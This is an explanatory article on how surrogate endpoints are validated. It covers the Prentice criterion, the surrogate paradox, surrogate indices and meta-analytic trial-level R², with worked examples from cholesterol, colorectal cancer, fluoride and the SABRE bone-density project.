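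Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how hard the criterion is to meet. Researchers wanted to judge screening programmes by the number of advanced cancers, without waiting for deaths. The criterion then requires that women with an advanced cancer have the same risk of dying whether or not they went to screening, and likewise for women without one. The first condition needs a definition of "advanced" so narrow that screening no longer affects the risk of dying once a cancer meets it. The second conflicts with this, because it needs a definition broad enough to include almost every cancer that could kill.

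Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding such measures, and pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial. Participants in the treatment group had lower blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less than the others, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. One possible reason is that lowering a risk factor takes years to help and may never make up for the earlier damage. A patient whose blood pressure has just fallen to 140 would then face a higher risk than one whose pressure was always 140, and the criterion would fail even if the treatment had no side effects.

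### Why one trial rarely settles the matter

To check the criterion, investigators compare treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value, hoping to find no difference in the outcome. If they find a clear difference, they can reject the surrogate. If they find none, the surrogate may be good, or the trial may have been too small to detect one. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, conclude that the criteria can rule out a bad surrogate but can never prove that one is good.

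Freedman and colleagues had this problem when they analysed a trial in which 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol took either the drug cholestyramine or placebo for an average of 7.4 years. About 6.9 percent of the men on the drug and 8.8 percent of those on placebo had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease after the first year. The treatment effect, measured as the logarithm of the odds ratio, was −0.26 with a standard error of 0.12. When the researchers compared men with similar cholesterol levels one year into the trial, the effect shrank to −0.13 and was no longer statistically significant. The data were therefore consistent with the Prentice criterion, but also with a substantial effect that bypassed cholesterol.

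To get a more informative answer, Freedman and colleagues proposed the proportion of the treatment effect explained:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect ÷ unadjusted effect)

The adjusted effect is the treatment effect that remains among patients with the same surrogate value. If the criterion holds, the adjusted effect is zero and the proportion of the treatment effect explained by the surrogate is 1. For cholesterol, the estimated proportion was 0.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 5.91. The upper end makes no sense as a proportion, and the authors call the interval too wide to be useful.

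They calculated how large a treatment effect a trial would need to show that a surrogate explains most of it. If the surrogate truly explains the whole effect, and the effect before adjusting for the surrogate is four times its standard error, the trial has about a 92 percent chance of showing that the surrogate explains more than half of the effect, but only a 25 percent chance of showing that it explains more than three quarters. The cholestyramine effect was just over twice its standard error. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of patients, reaching four times would have taken roughly 13,000 men, followed for the same seven years. A trial of that size would already have shown how the drug affects heart attacks, so the surrogate would have been useful only for testing later drugs.

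Measurement error is another problem. Cholesterol varies within a person, and a single reading one year into a seven-year trial captures only part of what the drug did. Even if the drug's whole effect came through cholesterol, adjusting for one noisy reading would leave some of that effect unexplained. Freedman and colleagues therefore considered their result encouraging, at least for drugs that work like cholestyramine.

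The proportion explained has a deeper flaw, which is that it can be negative in a trial of any size. In the invented example, the drug raises deaths by 4.6 percentage points. The death rate is 6 points higher in treated than in untreated patients among those with the marker, and 6.5 points higher among those without it. The adjusted effect is the average of these differences, weighted by the shares in the treated group, which is 6.4 points (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 6.5). The proportion explained is therefore 1 − 6.4 ÷ 4.6, or about −39 percent.

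A share of a total cannot be negative. The figure is negative here because the total effect combines a 1.8-point benefit associated with the loss of the marker and a 6.4-point harm unrelated to that loss. Suppose a milder drug removed the marker just as well but added only 1 point to every patient's risk. It would lower deaths by 0.8 points overall, and the proportion explained would be 225 percent. The figure exceeds 100 percent because the drug has a harmful effect that the surrogate does not capture, but a reader could easily take it as a sign of an excellent surrogate.

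The result also depends on the scale used to measure effects. In an example by Freedman and colleagues, the same data give 50 percent with the logarithm of the odds ratio and 73 percent with excess odds. They admit that the choice of scale is often somewhat arbitrary.

### Three routes to the surrogate paradox

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) defines the surrogate paradox as a case in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways this can happen.

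**The treatment may have a harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate.** This happens in the invented example, and it is also the most likely explanation of the deaths in CAST, where the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but made episodes of poor blood supply more deadly. To rule it out, researchers have to know what else the treatment does, and a surrogate chosen for its link to the disease is unlikely to reveal this.

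**A common cause of the surrogate and the outcome.** Suppose fever helps patients fight an infection, but severe infections cause fever more often. Half of the patients have a severe infection, and 90 percent of these have a fever, compared with 10 percent of those with a mild infection. Severe infections kill 20 percent of patients with a fever and 24 percent of those without. Mild infections kill 2 percent of patients with a fever and 3 percent of those without. These numbers are invented too.

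Fever can predict death because severe infections make both more likely, even if fever itself does not cause deaths. A doctor who cannot see how severe an infection is will find that 18.2 percent of patients with a fever die, compared with 5.1 percent of those without one, and will conclude that fever is dangerous. But a drug that only removes the fever raises deaths from about 11.7 to 13.5 percent.

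Randomisation does not prevent this, because the investigators assign the drug at random but not the fever. The Prentice criterion also fails here, even though the drug acts only through fever. Among patients without a fever, 5.1 percent of the untreated and 13.5 percent of the treated die, because the untreated ones are mostly mild cases, while the treated ones include both mild and severe cases. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, consider this kind of confounding extremely common. Their example is a streaming service, where people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. An analyst who overlooks free time will overestimate how much a feature that increases viewing helps to retain subscribers.

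A treatment may raise the surrogate, S, only in people for whom S matters little. Suppose a treatment raises S by 1 in 90 percent of people, and each unit of S improves their outcome by 0.1. In the other 10 percent, the treatment lowers S by 2, and each unit of S improves the outcome by 1.

| | 90% of people | 10% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in S | +1 | −2 | +0.7 |
| Value of one unit of S | 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 |
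| Change in the outcome | +0.1 | −2 | −0.11 |

On average, the treatment raises the surrogate S by 0.7, and each unit of S raises the outcome by 0.19, so an analyst who multiplies the two averages expects a gain of 0.13. The outcome instead falls by 0.11. The forecast fails even though the treatment affects the outcome only through S and more S helps everyone, because the people who lose S are those who benefit from it most. Similarly, a new feature at a streaming service might greatly increase viewing among loyal subscribers, who were going to stay anyway, and slightly reduce it among those about to leave. Viewing would then rise while subscriptions fell.

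One hidden trait can produce both confounding and this mismatch. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats a numerical example in which a drug raises the share of patients with a favourable surrogate by 62 percentage points. A favourable surrogate raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 points on average, and the drug affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Yet the drug lowers the chance of a good outcome by 5 points. This happens because the surrogate strongly affects the outcome in only 30 percent of patients, and the drug makes the surrogate worse in that group. In the other 70 percent, the drug improves the surrogate, but this has almost no effect on the outcome.

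These routes overlap with four causal diagrams that Thomas Fleming and David DeMets published in 1996 to explain why surrogates fail. In one diagram, which shows a common cause, the disease causes both the surrogate and the outcome, but the surrogate does not cause the outcome, so a drug can change the surrogate without doing any good. In another, which shows the bypass, the drug has effects unrelated to the disease.

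The other two diagrams show errors that are usually less dangerous. A disease may harm patients through several pathways, while the drug blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. The benefit is then real but may be smaller than expected. Or the drug may work through a pathway that the surrogate does not reflect, so a trial based on the surrogate misses a useful drug. None of the four diagrams shows that the surrogate may change in some patients but matter in others, because the arrows do not distinguish between patients.

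VanderWeele turned the three routes into questions for anyone who proposes a surrogate. Might the treatment harm patients in a way that the surrogate does not measure? Might a common cause explain the link between surrogate and outcome? Might the people whose surrogate changes with treatment be different from those whose outcome depends on the surrogate? MacCormick and colleagues point out that the answers are judgements based on prior knowledge of the disease and the treatment. Answering "probably not" to all three justifies more confidence in the surrogate, but a "yes" does not prove that it will mislead.

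Even a surrogate that passes every check in one study can mislead in the next, because the treatment or the patients may differ. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) ask how far the relation between surrogate and outcome would have to shift in the new study before an apparent benefit became a harm. In the invented example, the shift would be large enough if the drug added more than 1.8 percentage points to every patient's risk. The researchers simulate many such shifts and count how often the treatment is harmful. The count depends on which shifts they consider plausible, and they cannot learn which ones are from a study that doesn't measure the true outcome.

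### Comparing patients of the same kind

The Prentice criterion compares treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate value, but these may be quite different people, as the fever example shows. In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a criterion that avoids this problem. As Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision-making*, it starts from the idea that each patient has two potential surrogate values, one with the drug and one without. A trial reveals only one of them. Frangakis and Rubin group patients by this pair of values. Because the pair does not depend on which treatment a patient receives, comparing treated and untreated patients within a group is fair.

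A measure is a principal surrogate if the drug affects the true outcome only in patients whose surrogate value it also changes. Frangakis and Rubin call this property causal necessity. They also require that the surrogate predict the outcome well in future studies.

Nobody can see which group a patient belongs to. Suppose the invented drug never produces the marker in a patient who would not otherwise have it. Then 20 percent of patients have the marker with or without the drug, 60 percent lose it if treated, and 20 percent never have it. An untreated patient with the marker might belong to either of the first two groups, and no examination can show which. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, note that even a randomised trial cannot resolve this, and propose judging a surrogate by the worst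 case the data allow.

That worst case can be bad. The table below gives one set of risks that reproduces every figure in the invented trial.

| Patients | Share | Risk of death untreated | Risk of death treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker with or without the drug | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Marker only without the drug | 60% | 2% | 9.7% |
| No marker either way | 20% | 1% | 1% |

If these are the true risks, the marker is a principal surrogate, since the drug has no effect on patients whose marker it leaves unchanged. But the drug raises the risk of death almost fivefold in every patient whose marker it removes. Causal necessity means only that the drug does nothing where the marker stays the same, so it does not ensure that a favourable change in the marker brings a favourable change in the outcome.

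Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who study causal inference, made a more general objection. According to Yin and colleagues, they constructed one surrogate that satisfies the principal criterion but is useless for prediction, and another that fails the criterion but predicts treatment effects reliably. The first case can arise if a drug changes the surrogate in every patient. There are then no unchanged patients to examine, so the surrogate passes regardless of how the drug affects the outcome. The second can arise if a gauge shows blood pressure only to the nearest 10 mm Hg. Some patients' readings will stay the same although their pressure and their risk of stroke have fallen, so the reading fails the criterion. Averaged over thousands of patients, it could still forecast the effect of blood-pressure drugs very well.

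The objection is serious because people use surrogates to predict outcomes. The criterion tests whether the drug can affect the outcome without affecting the surrogate, which is different from testing how well the surrogate predicts, so a good predictor can fail it and a worthless one can pass.

All these criteria concern averages or distributions over many patients, so a forecast can be correct even when the treatment harms some of them. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which the Prentice criterion holds exactly, the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, and an improvement in the surrogate harms nobody. The treatment improves the average outcome by 3 percentage points, but it helps 26.5 percent of people and harms 23.5 percent.

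### Combining several early measures

If a treatment works through several pathways, one measure will rarely capture them all, but a set of measures might. Athey, Chetty and colleagues used this idea to develop the surrogate index for economics (*The Surrogate Index*, 2025). For example, an education programme may raise later wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills. Mathematics scores alone would miss the gains in language and social skills.

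The method needs two sets of data. In the first, researchers observe the early measures and the long-run outcome, but not necessarily any treatment. They use it to work out the outcome that they would expect for each combination of early measures, and this expected outcome is the surrogate index. The second set comes from an experiment that recorded the treatment and the early measures but is too recent for the long-run outcome. The researchers calculate the index for each participant and compare its average in the treated and untreated groups. In the simplest, linear case with two early measures, the estimate is

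effect on Y = γ₁ × (effect on S₁) + γ₂ × (effect on S₂)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the weights that best predict the outcome in the first data set. The data therefore decide how much each measure counts, where researchers would otherwise rely on their own judgement.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Treatment in the experiment must be random, or as good as random once the researchers adjust for the participants' characteristics. The early measures must together satisfy the Prentice criterion. The relation between the early measures and the outcome must also be the same in both data sets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Randomisation satisfies the first assumption. The other two are as demanding as anything in Prentice's paper, and researchers cannot check them with the two data sets, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome.

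Adding measures makes the Prentice criterion more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a firm that judges advertisements by clicks. In the firm's past data, which came from informative advertisements, people who clicked often went on to buy. If a clickbait advertisement then attracts many clicks from people with no interest in the product, the firm will overestimate sales. It will overestimate them by less if it also records how long visitors stay on its website. Athey and colleagues make the same argument about schools that teach to the test, where results on several tests should be harder to distort than results on one. But an unrecorded common cause of the early measures and the outcome can bias an index, however many measures it includes.

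Athey and colleagues tested the method on data from a randomised trial of a Californian job-training programme, which had followed participants for nine years. They treated one site, Riverside, as the new experiment and set aside its long-run results. Riverside had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the comparison group. They estimated the index from 13,725 people at three other sites. In Riverside, the programme had raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

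| Early data used | Effect on employment in that period | Nine-year effect forecast by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect. Anyone who had assumed that the early effect of 11.7 points would last would have overestimated the true effect by more than 80 percent, because the programme's advantage faded. For earnings, the index predicted a gain of 239 dollars a quarter, close to the true gain of 249.

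The researchers had the true long-run results, so they could also check the assumptions. Once six quarters of data were taken into account, being in the programme made almost no further difference to the nine-year employment rate, as the Prentice criterion requires. The comparability assumption failed, because people in Riverside had an employment rate about 1 percentage point lower than people elsewhere with the same early record and background. That difference was small but too large to be due to chance, and the forecast was still good.

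The test was also easier than many real uses would be. The outcome was average employment over 36 quarters, and the surrogate was employment in the first six, so it made up a sixth of the outcome. Both also measured the same kind of thing, unlike blood pressure and stroke. Athey and colleagues show how much the result depends on each assumption by dropping them one at a time. Without the Prentice criterion, the six quarters of data are compatible with any long-run effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Without comparability, the range is from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4.

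A test on school subsidies in Colombia shows how much forecasts can depend on the choice of measures. The economist David Rhys Bernard built an index using one randomised trial of cash payments to students and checked it on another, to forecast who would enter or complete higher education within 12 years. With all the early measures, the forecasts were close to the true effects, but almost all of the accuracy came from one measure, whether students had entered higher education within eight years. Without it, an index built from school enrolment, repeated grades and dropping out forecast an effect near zero for the programme that had worked. The other programmes had no clear long-run effect, so forecasting their effects correctly was not difficult.

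Rhys Bernard could tell which early measures mattered because the trials had run for 12 years. Nobody could have told from the early measures alone. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers build a public library of surrogate indices that records which early measures have reproduced known long-run effects across several studies of the same kind of programme.

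## What does evidence from many trials add?

A trial that measures both the surrogate and the true outcome gives one treatment effect on each. One pair of effects can't show a pattern, but with twenty trials, researchers can plot twenty pairs, fit a line, and see how well the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome. Regulators have to make the same kind of prediction when they know a new drug's effect on the surrogate but not on the outcome. The Prentice criterion is stricter because it requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. Tyler VanderWeele, who described the three routes to the surrogate paradox, argued that comparing many trials may be the most promising of four approaches to judging surrogates, according to *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*.

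### One pair of effects per trial

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, worked out what became the standard method. It has two steps. The first estimates the effects within each trial. Let Z be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and let αᵢ and βᵢ be the treatment effects in trial i on the surrogate S and the true outcome Y:

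S = mᵢ + αᵢZ + error

Y = nᵢ + βᵢZ + error

Here mᵢ and nᵢ are the averages without treatment, and the errors are the differences among patients who received the same treatment. The two errors are usually correlated. For example, a patient whose cancer grows slowly tends to live longer.

The next step treats each trial as a single data point. The effects vary from trial to trial around their averages, α and β. Call the variance of the effects on the surrogate V_S, the variance of the effects on the outcome V_Y, and their covariance C. If a new trial finds an effect α₀ on the surrogate, the predicted effect on the outcome is

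β₀ = β + (C ÷ V_S) × (α₀ − α)

The trial-level R² measures how good such predictions are:

R² = C² ÷ (V_S × V_Y)

R² is the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for. If V_Y is the total variance of the effects on the outcome, the variance that remains is V_Y × (1 − R²). When R² is 1, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly. When R² is 0, it predicts no better than the average effect on the outcome in the earlier trials. A fuller version of the model also uses the average surrogate value in untreated patients.

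Trials differ in their patients, doses and designs, which usually makes them harder to combine. Buyse and colleagues consider these differences an advantage here, because a relation that holds despite them is more likely to hold in the next trial.

They tried the method on four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients. The trials compared two drugs with the same two plus a third. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the true outcome was survival. Four trials are too few for this method, so the researchers split the two larger ones by treatment centre. This gave them 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each, and the trial-level R² was 0.94.

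In one of the smaller trials, with 274 patients, the third drug lengthened the time to progression by about 28 percent. The researchers used the two larger trials to predict that survival would be 19 percent longer, and it was 15 percent longer. But the predicted range ran from 8 percent shorter to 53 percent longer. So even with an R² of 0.94, a trial of this size could not have shown through the surrogate that the drug lengthened survival.

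The R² may also partly reflect noise. In a centre with a handful of patients, the estimated treatment effects are mostly noise, which tends to move both effects in the same direction because a patient whose cancer happens to progress late usually also dies late. A strong link between the two outcomes in individual patients can therefore look like a link between treatment effects. When Buyse and colleagues used a model that separates noise from real differences between centres, R² was almost the same, at 0.95, but its standard error rose from 0.017 to 0.098.

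Models of this kind need many trials whose effects really differ. In simulations with ten trials and small differences between them, the researchers could fit the model in only 44 percent of attempts, compared with 98 percent with 50 trials. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) reports that the full model still could not be fitted to either of two real data sets, and instead uses a simpler regression that gives larger trials more weight.

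### When patients and trials disagree

A measure can show which patients will live longer without showing which drugs lengthen life. In an invented example, patients whose tumours shrink live six months longer than the others in each of four cancer trials, whichever treatment they received. An analyst might then estimate how much the new drug lengthens life on average by multiplying six months by the extra share of patients whose tumours shrink on it.

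| Trial | Extra patients whose tumours shrink | Forecast gain in survival | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 100 | 0.6 months | 1 month |
| B | 20 in 100 | 1.2 months | None |
| C | 30 in 100 | 1.8 months | None |
| D | 40 in 100 | 2.4 months | 1 month |

In every trial, patients whose tumours shrink tend to live longer. Across the four trials, however, R² is exactly zero, so a drug's effect on shrinkage does not help predict its effect on survival. This could happen if tumours shrink mainly in patients who would have lived longer anyway, or if the drugs that shrink the most tumours are also the most toxic.

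Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, describe a similar case from real trials. Patients whose tumours shrank lived significantly longer. The treatments also had highly significant effects on shrinkage, but these effects correlated very poorly with the effects on survival. The researchers conclude that an association among patients is useful for managing their care, but that predicting a treatment's benefit requires an association among trials.

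A surrogate can also be more reliable for trial averages than for individuals. One blood-pressure reading is a rough guide to a person's risk of stroke, partly because pressure varies from hour to hour. These fluctuations largely average out in a trial with thousands of participants, so the average fall in pressure may closely track the fall in strokes.

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues wanted a surrogate to show a strong association both among patients and among trials. Some current rules are more lenient. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) applies one under which a surrogate whose association among trials is too weak can still count as "reasonably likely" to predict benefit if its association among patients is strong enough. CAST shows the risk, since extra heartbeats also predicted death among patients.

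### How much uncertainty does R² leave?

Relative risk is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. Its natural logarithm is 0 when the treatment makes no difference and negative when it helps. Suppose that the effects of a group of treatments on log relative risk vary between trials with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the surrogate has an R² of 0.65, the standard deviation that remains after the prediction is

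0.2 × √(1 − 0.65) = 0.118

A 95 percent prediction interval extends 1.96 times this far on either side, or about 0.23. The interval therefore excludes harm only if the predicted log relative risk is below −0.23, a relative risk of about 0.79. For a drug predicted from the surrogate to prevent 15 percent of deaths, the interval would still include an increase in deaths.

| Trial-level R² | 95% margin on log relative risk | Predicted relative risk needed to exclude harm |
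|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | Below 0.68 |
| 0.41 | 0.30 | Below 0.74 |
| 0.65 | 0.23 | Below 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | Below 0.88 |

An R² of 0.65 removes about two thirds of the variance but shrinks the margin of error by only 41 percent, because the margin depends on the square root of the variance. Halving the margin requires an R² of 0.75.

These figures assume that researchers know the line exactly and have measured the new drug's effect on the surrogate without error. If they had fitted the line to only ten trials, the margin for a typical new trial would grow from 0.23 to about 0.29, and the predicted relative risk would have to be below 0.75. The margin would be wider still for a drug with an unusually large or small effect on the surrogate.

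*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains an objection by Gail and colleagues that, unless R² is 1, some of this uncertainty about the true outcome remains however many patients are in the new drug's trial. With enough patients, a trial that measures the true outcome directly can make the uncertainty as small as anyone likes.

### The surrogate threshold effect

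A drug developer cannot tell from R² alone how large an effect on the surrogate must be to predict a benefit. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a measure of this. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the prediction interval excludes the possibility of no benefit. If, in the example above, each additional point on the surrogate lowers the log relative risk by 0.1 and the line passes through zero, the threshold is 2.3 points when R² is 0.65 and 1.2 points when it is 0.9.

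The colorectal study by Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues used ten trials in early disease, with 10,255 patients, and ten in advanced disease, with 3,089. In early disease, the surrogate was the time until the cancer returned or the patient died. Treatment effects on this surrogate had a correlation of 0.94 with effects on survival (R² = 0.88). The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.93, so a treatment has to reduce the rate of recurrence or death by at least 7 percent before anyone can predict longer survival. Some of the correlation is unsurprising because the surrogate includes deaths.

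In advanced disease, the surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died, and the correlation was 0.99. But this result depended heavily on one trial of 150 patients that showed exceptionally large benefits. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.74, and the required reduction in the rate of progression or death rose from 14 to 23 percent. The researchers found nothing wrong with the trial, so they kept it. They concluded that validation needs treatments that differ widely in effectiveness, because otherwise one or two extreme trials determine the fitted line.

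The threshold also depends on the size of the new trial. *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer* uses the time until recurrence or death as the surrogate, and its threshold ranges from a hazard ratio of 0.46 for a relatively small trial to 0.66 for a large one. The study also tested its predictions on trials left out of the calculation. Every result fell within the 95 percent prediction interval, but the intervals were wide. For a Spanish trial, the predicted hazard ratio for death was 0.53, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.83, and the observed ratio was 0.38.

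Researchers disagree on how high R² should be. Weir and Taylor note that some agencies, including Germany's health-technology institute, use fixed cut-offs, but add that context surely matters too. Studies of bone density often cite 0.65 as a target. But Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues considered 0.69 too low in a trial of treatment for an eye disease, where the surrogate was the change in patients' sight after six months and the outcome was the same measurement after a year. The association among patients was also weak, at 0.48. An earlier reading of the same measure may therefore be a poor surrogate for a later one.

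Blood pressure shows why a fixed cut-off can mislead. It is one of the best-supported surrogates in medicine, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses it as an example of a surrogate for stroke, heart disease and death. Yet IFP, a Washington think tank, gives an R² of only 0.58 for diastolic pressure (the lower figure in a reading) as a surrogate for stroke. R² measures how well the surrogate explains differences between trials, so it can be modest when most treatments help by similar amounts. If the effects on log relative risk had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.2, an R² of 0.58 would be enough to exclude harm at any predicted relative risk below 0.94. The pooled analysis of 123 studies, in which lowering blood pressure prevented strokes, therefore supports blood pressure as a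 surrogate more strongly than the R² suggests.

### Fluoride made bones denser and weaker

Bone density has failed as a surrogate for one treatment and passed validation for others. People with denser bones break them less often, so doctors looked for drugs that raise density. By the late 1980s, the drug known to raise density most was sodium fluoride, which eight European regulators had approved, according to Erviti, Gorricho and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking the Appraisal and Approval of Drugs for Fracture Prevention*.

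In 1990, Riggs and colleagues reported a four-year trial in 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who had already fractured a vertebra. Half took 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day, half took placebo, and all took calcium. According to an account by the National Academies, fluoride raised bone density by 35 percent in the lower spine and 12 percent in the neck of the thigh bone compared with placebo, but lowered it by 4 percent in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone.

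The two groups had similar numbers of new vertebral fractures, but the women on fluoride had 72 fractures of other bones, compared with 24 among those on placebo. Erviti and colleagues put the relative risk of these other fractures at 3.2 (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 5.6).

Other trials found the same pattern in a milder form. Cochrane's *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density at the lumbar spine* reviews eleven trials with 1,429 participants. After four years, fluoride had raised density in the lower spine by 16 percent compared with the control groups, but had not clearly reduced vertebral fractures. The risk of other fractures was 1.85 times as high, and it rose most at high doses and with tablets that released fluoride quickly. The tripling in the 1990 trial is therefore probably not typical of fluoride at every dose.

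According to IFP, the later explanation was that fluoride replaces part of the bone mineral with a different compound, which makes the tissue denser but also more brittle. Most other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that renew bone. Antiresorptive drugs slow bone breakdown, and anabolic drugs stimulate new growth. After the fluoride trial, regulators lost confidence in bone density as a surrogate, and from the mid-1990s they approved osteoporosis drugs based on large trials that counted fractures.

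### The SABRE project

Trials that count fractures became very expensive. IFP estimates that they typically need 10,000 to 16,000 participants, last three to five years or longer, and cost more than $500 million. In 2013, Mary Bouxsein of Harvard Medical School and several colleagues founded the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint (SABRE) to find out whether bone density could replace fractures after all.

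The data already existed, because almost every osteoporosis trial had measured both. But they were scattered among companies, and some trials had changed owners through mergers. The project spent years locating data sets and negotiating access, on a budget of about 2 million dollars. Dennis Black, one of its leaders, told UCSF that it collected data from 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients. *Diabetes Mellitus and the Benefit of Antiresorptive Therapy on Fracture Risk* reports that some sponsors could not or would not supply their data. If drugs in the missing trials fitted the pattern less well, the published association would be too strong.

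The main analyses use the placebo-controlled trials. Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, included 22 of them, with 122,235 participants. For each trial, they calculated the drug's effect, relative to placebo, on hip bone density and on the risk of fracture over the whole trial. They fitted a line through these pairs of effects, giving more weight to trials with more precise results. The table shows R², with the surrogate threshold effect in brackets. This threshold is the smallest percentage gain in hip density over placebo at which the line predicts fewer fractures.

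| Type of fracture | Density at 12 months | Density at 18 months | Density at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebral, seen on X-ray | 0.59 (0.84%) | 0.69 (1.27%) | 0.73 (1.43%) |
| Hip | 0.27 (1.76%) | 0.39 (2.59%) | 0.41 (3.07%) |
| Non-vertebral | 0.27 (1.16%) | 0.49 (1.91%) | 0.53 (2.13%) |
| All clinical fractures | 0.46 (1.37%) | 0.64 (1.85%) | 0.71 (2.04%) |
| All fractures | 0.44 (1.30%) | 0.63 (1.65%) | 0.66 (1.83%) |

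Clinical fractures are non-vertebral fractures plus vertebral fractures that come to a doctor's attention. If a new drug raises hip density by 2.5 percent more than placebo after two years, the line predicts fewer vertebral and clinical fractures, but it doesn't show whether the drug prevents hip fractures. The developer also has to allow for error in the density measurement, so the lower end of the confidence interval, not just the estimate, should exceed the threshold.

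The R² for hip fractures is low partly because the 24-month analysis included only 837 of them, compared with 4,402 vertebral fractures. Each trial's effect on hip fractures is therefore uncertain, and the points scatter more widely. The confidence interval for this R² runs from 0.02 to 0.65, which allows for almost no association. The weak result matters because a hip fracture is one of the worst consequences of osteoporosis.

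The association was stronger when density was measured over a longer period, which makes sense because density changes slowly and an early reading captures less of the drug's eventual effect. The comparison is inexact, though, because fewer trials measured density at 24 months than at 12, and for ten trials without an 18-month reading, the researchers used the average of the 12- and 24-month readings. The confidence intervals at the three times also overlap. The thresholds are lower at 12 months only because density has had less time to rise, so a shorter trial does not make it easier for a drug to pass.

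Romosozumab raised hip density by 6 percent in a year, while no other drug in the analysis raised it by more than 3.7 percent. Such an extreme trial could have determined the regression line, as in the colorectal study. When Vilaca and colleagues left it out, the 12-month R² for vertebral fractures rose only from 0.59 to 0.64.

The FDA qualified the percentage change in total hip density at 24 months as a validated surrogate endpoint on 19 December 2025, twelve years after the project began. Developers may now use it instead of fractures as the endpoint in late-stage trials of new treatments for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. According to IFP, it is the first surrogate endpoint to complete the qualification programme Congress created in 2016, and it could cut the size of a trial to 500–1,000 patients.

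### Does the relation hold for other kinds of drug?

Of the 22 placebo-controlled trials in SABRE, 17 tested antiresorptive drugs, which slow bone breakdown. The other five tested three drugs related to parathyroid hormone, which stimulate bone growth, as well as romosozumab and odanacatib, which affect breakdown and growth in unusual combinations. None of the 22 tested fluoride.

Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, could not analyse the five trials as a separate group because there were too few. They compared the results for all drugs with those for antiresorptive drugs alone. At 24 months, R² for vertebral fractures was 0.73 for all drugs and 0.78 for antiresorptives, and the thresholds were almost identical. For clinical fractures, R² was 0.71 for all drugs and 0.65 for antiresorptives.

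This comparison is weaker than it looks. Only two of the five trials had measured density at 24 months, so the analyses shared 12 of 14 trials for vertebral fractures and 13 of 15 for clinical fractures. The results would have been similar even if the two other drugs had behaved rather differently.

The results of individual trials are more informative. At 24 months, the results for both of the other drugs lay on the line. At 12 months, the result for romosozumab was within the prediction limits despite the drug's large effect on density, and the three hormone-related drugs prevented more vertebral fractures than predicted, though their results were imprecise. The researchers found a similar relation in three trials in which patients took a bone-building drug followed by an antiresorptive one. This is good evidence that the relation extends beyond antiresorptive drugs, but it comes from a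 few drugs that, like the antiresorptives, act through the body's own renewal of bone.

Erviti and colleagues reject bone density as a surrogate altogether. They wrote before SABRE published its results, and their case against density rests mainly on fluoride. But they also argue that trials should measure total harm as well as fractures, and the example of odanacatib supports this. The drug fitted the line relating density to fractures, and its trial met its goals, but its manufacturer, Merck, abandoned it after finding an increased risk of stroke in a programme with more than 16,000 women. A trial of 500 women that measured hip density would probably have missed that risk.

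### Could anyone have known about fluoride beforehand?

The same measurement, in similar patients, predicted the effect of fluoride wrongly and the effects of the drugs in SABRE fairly well. This is why a surrogate is validated only for a particular context of use.

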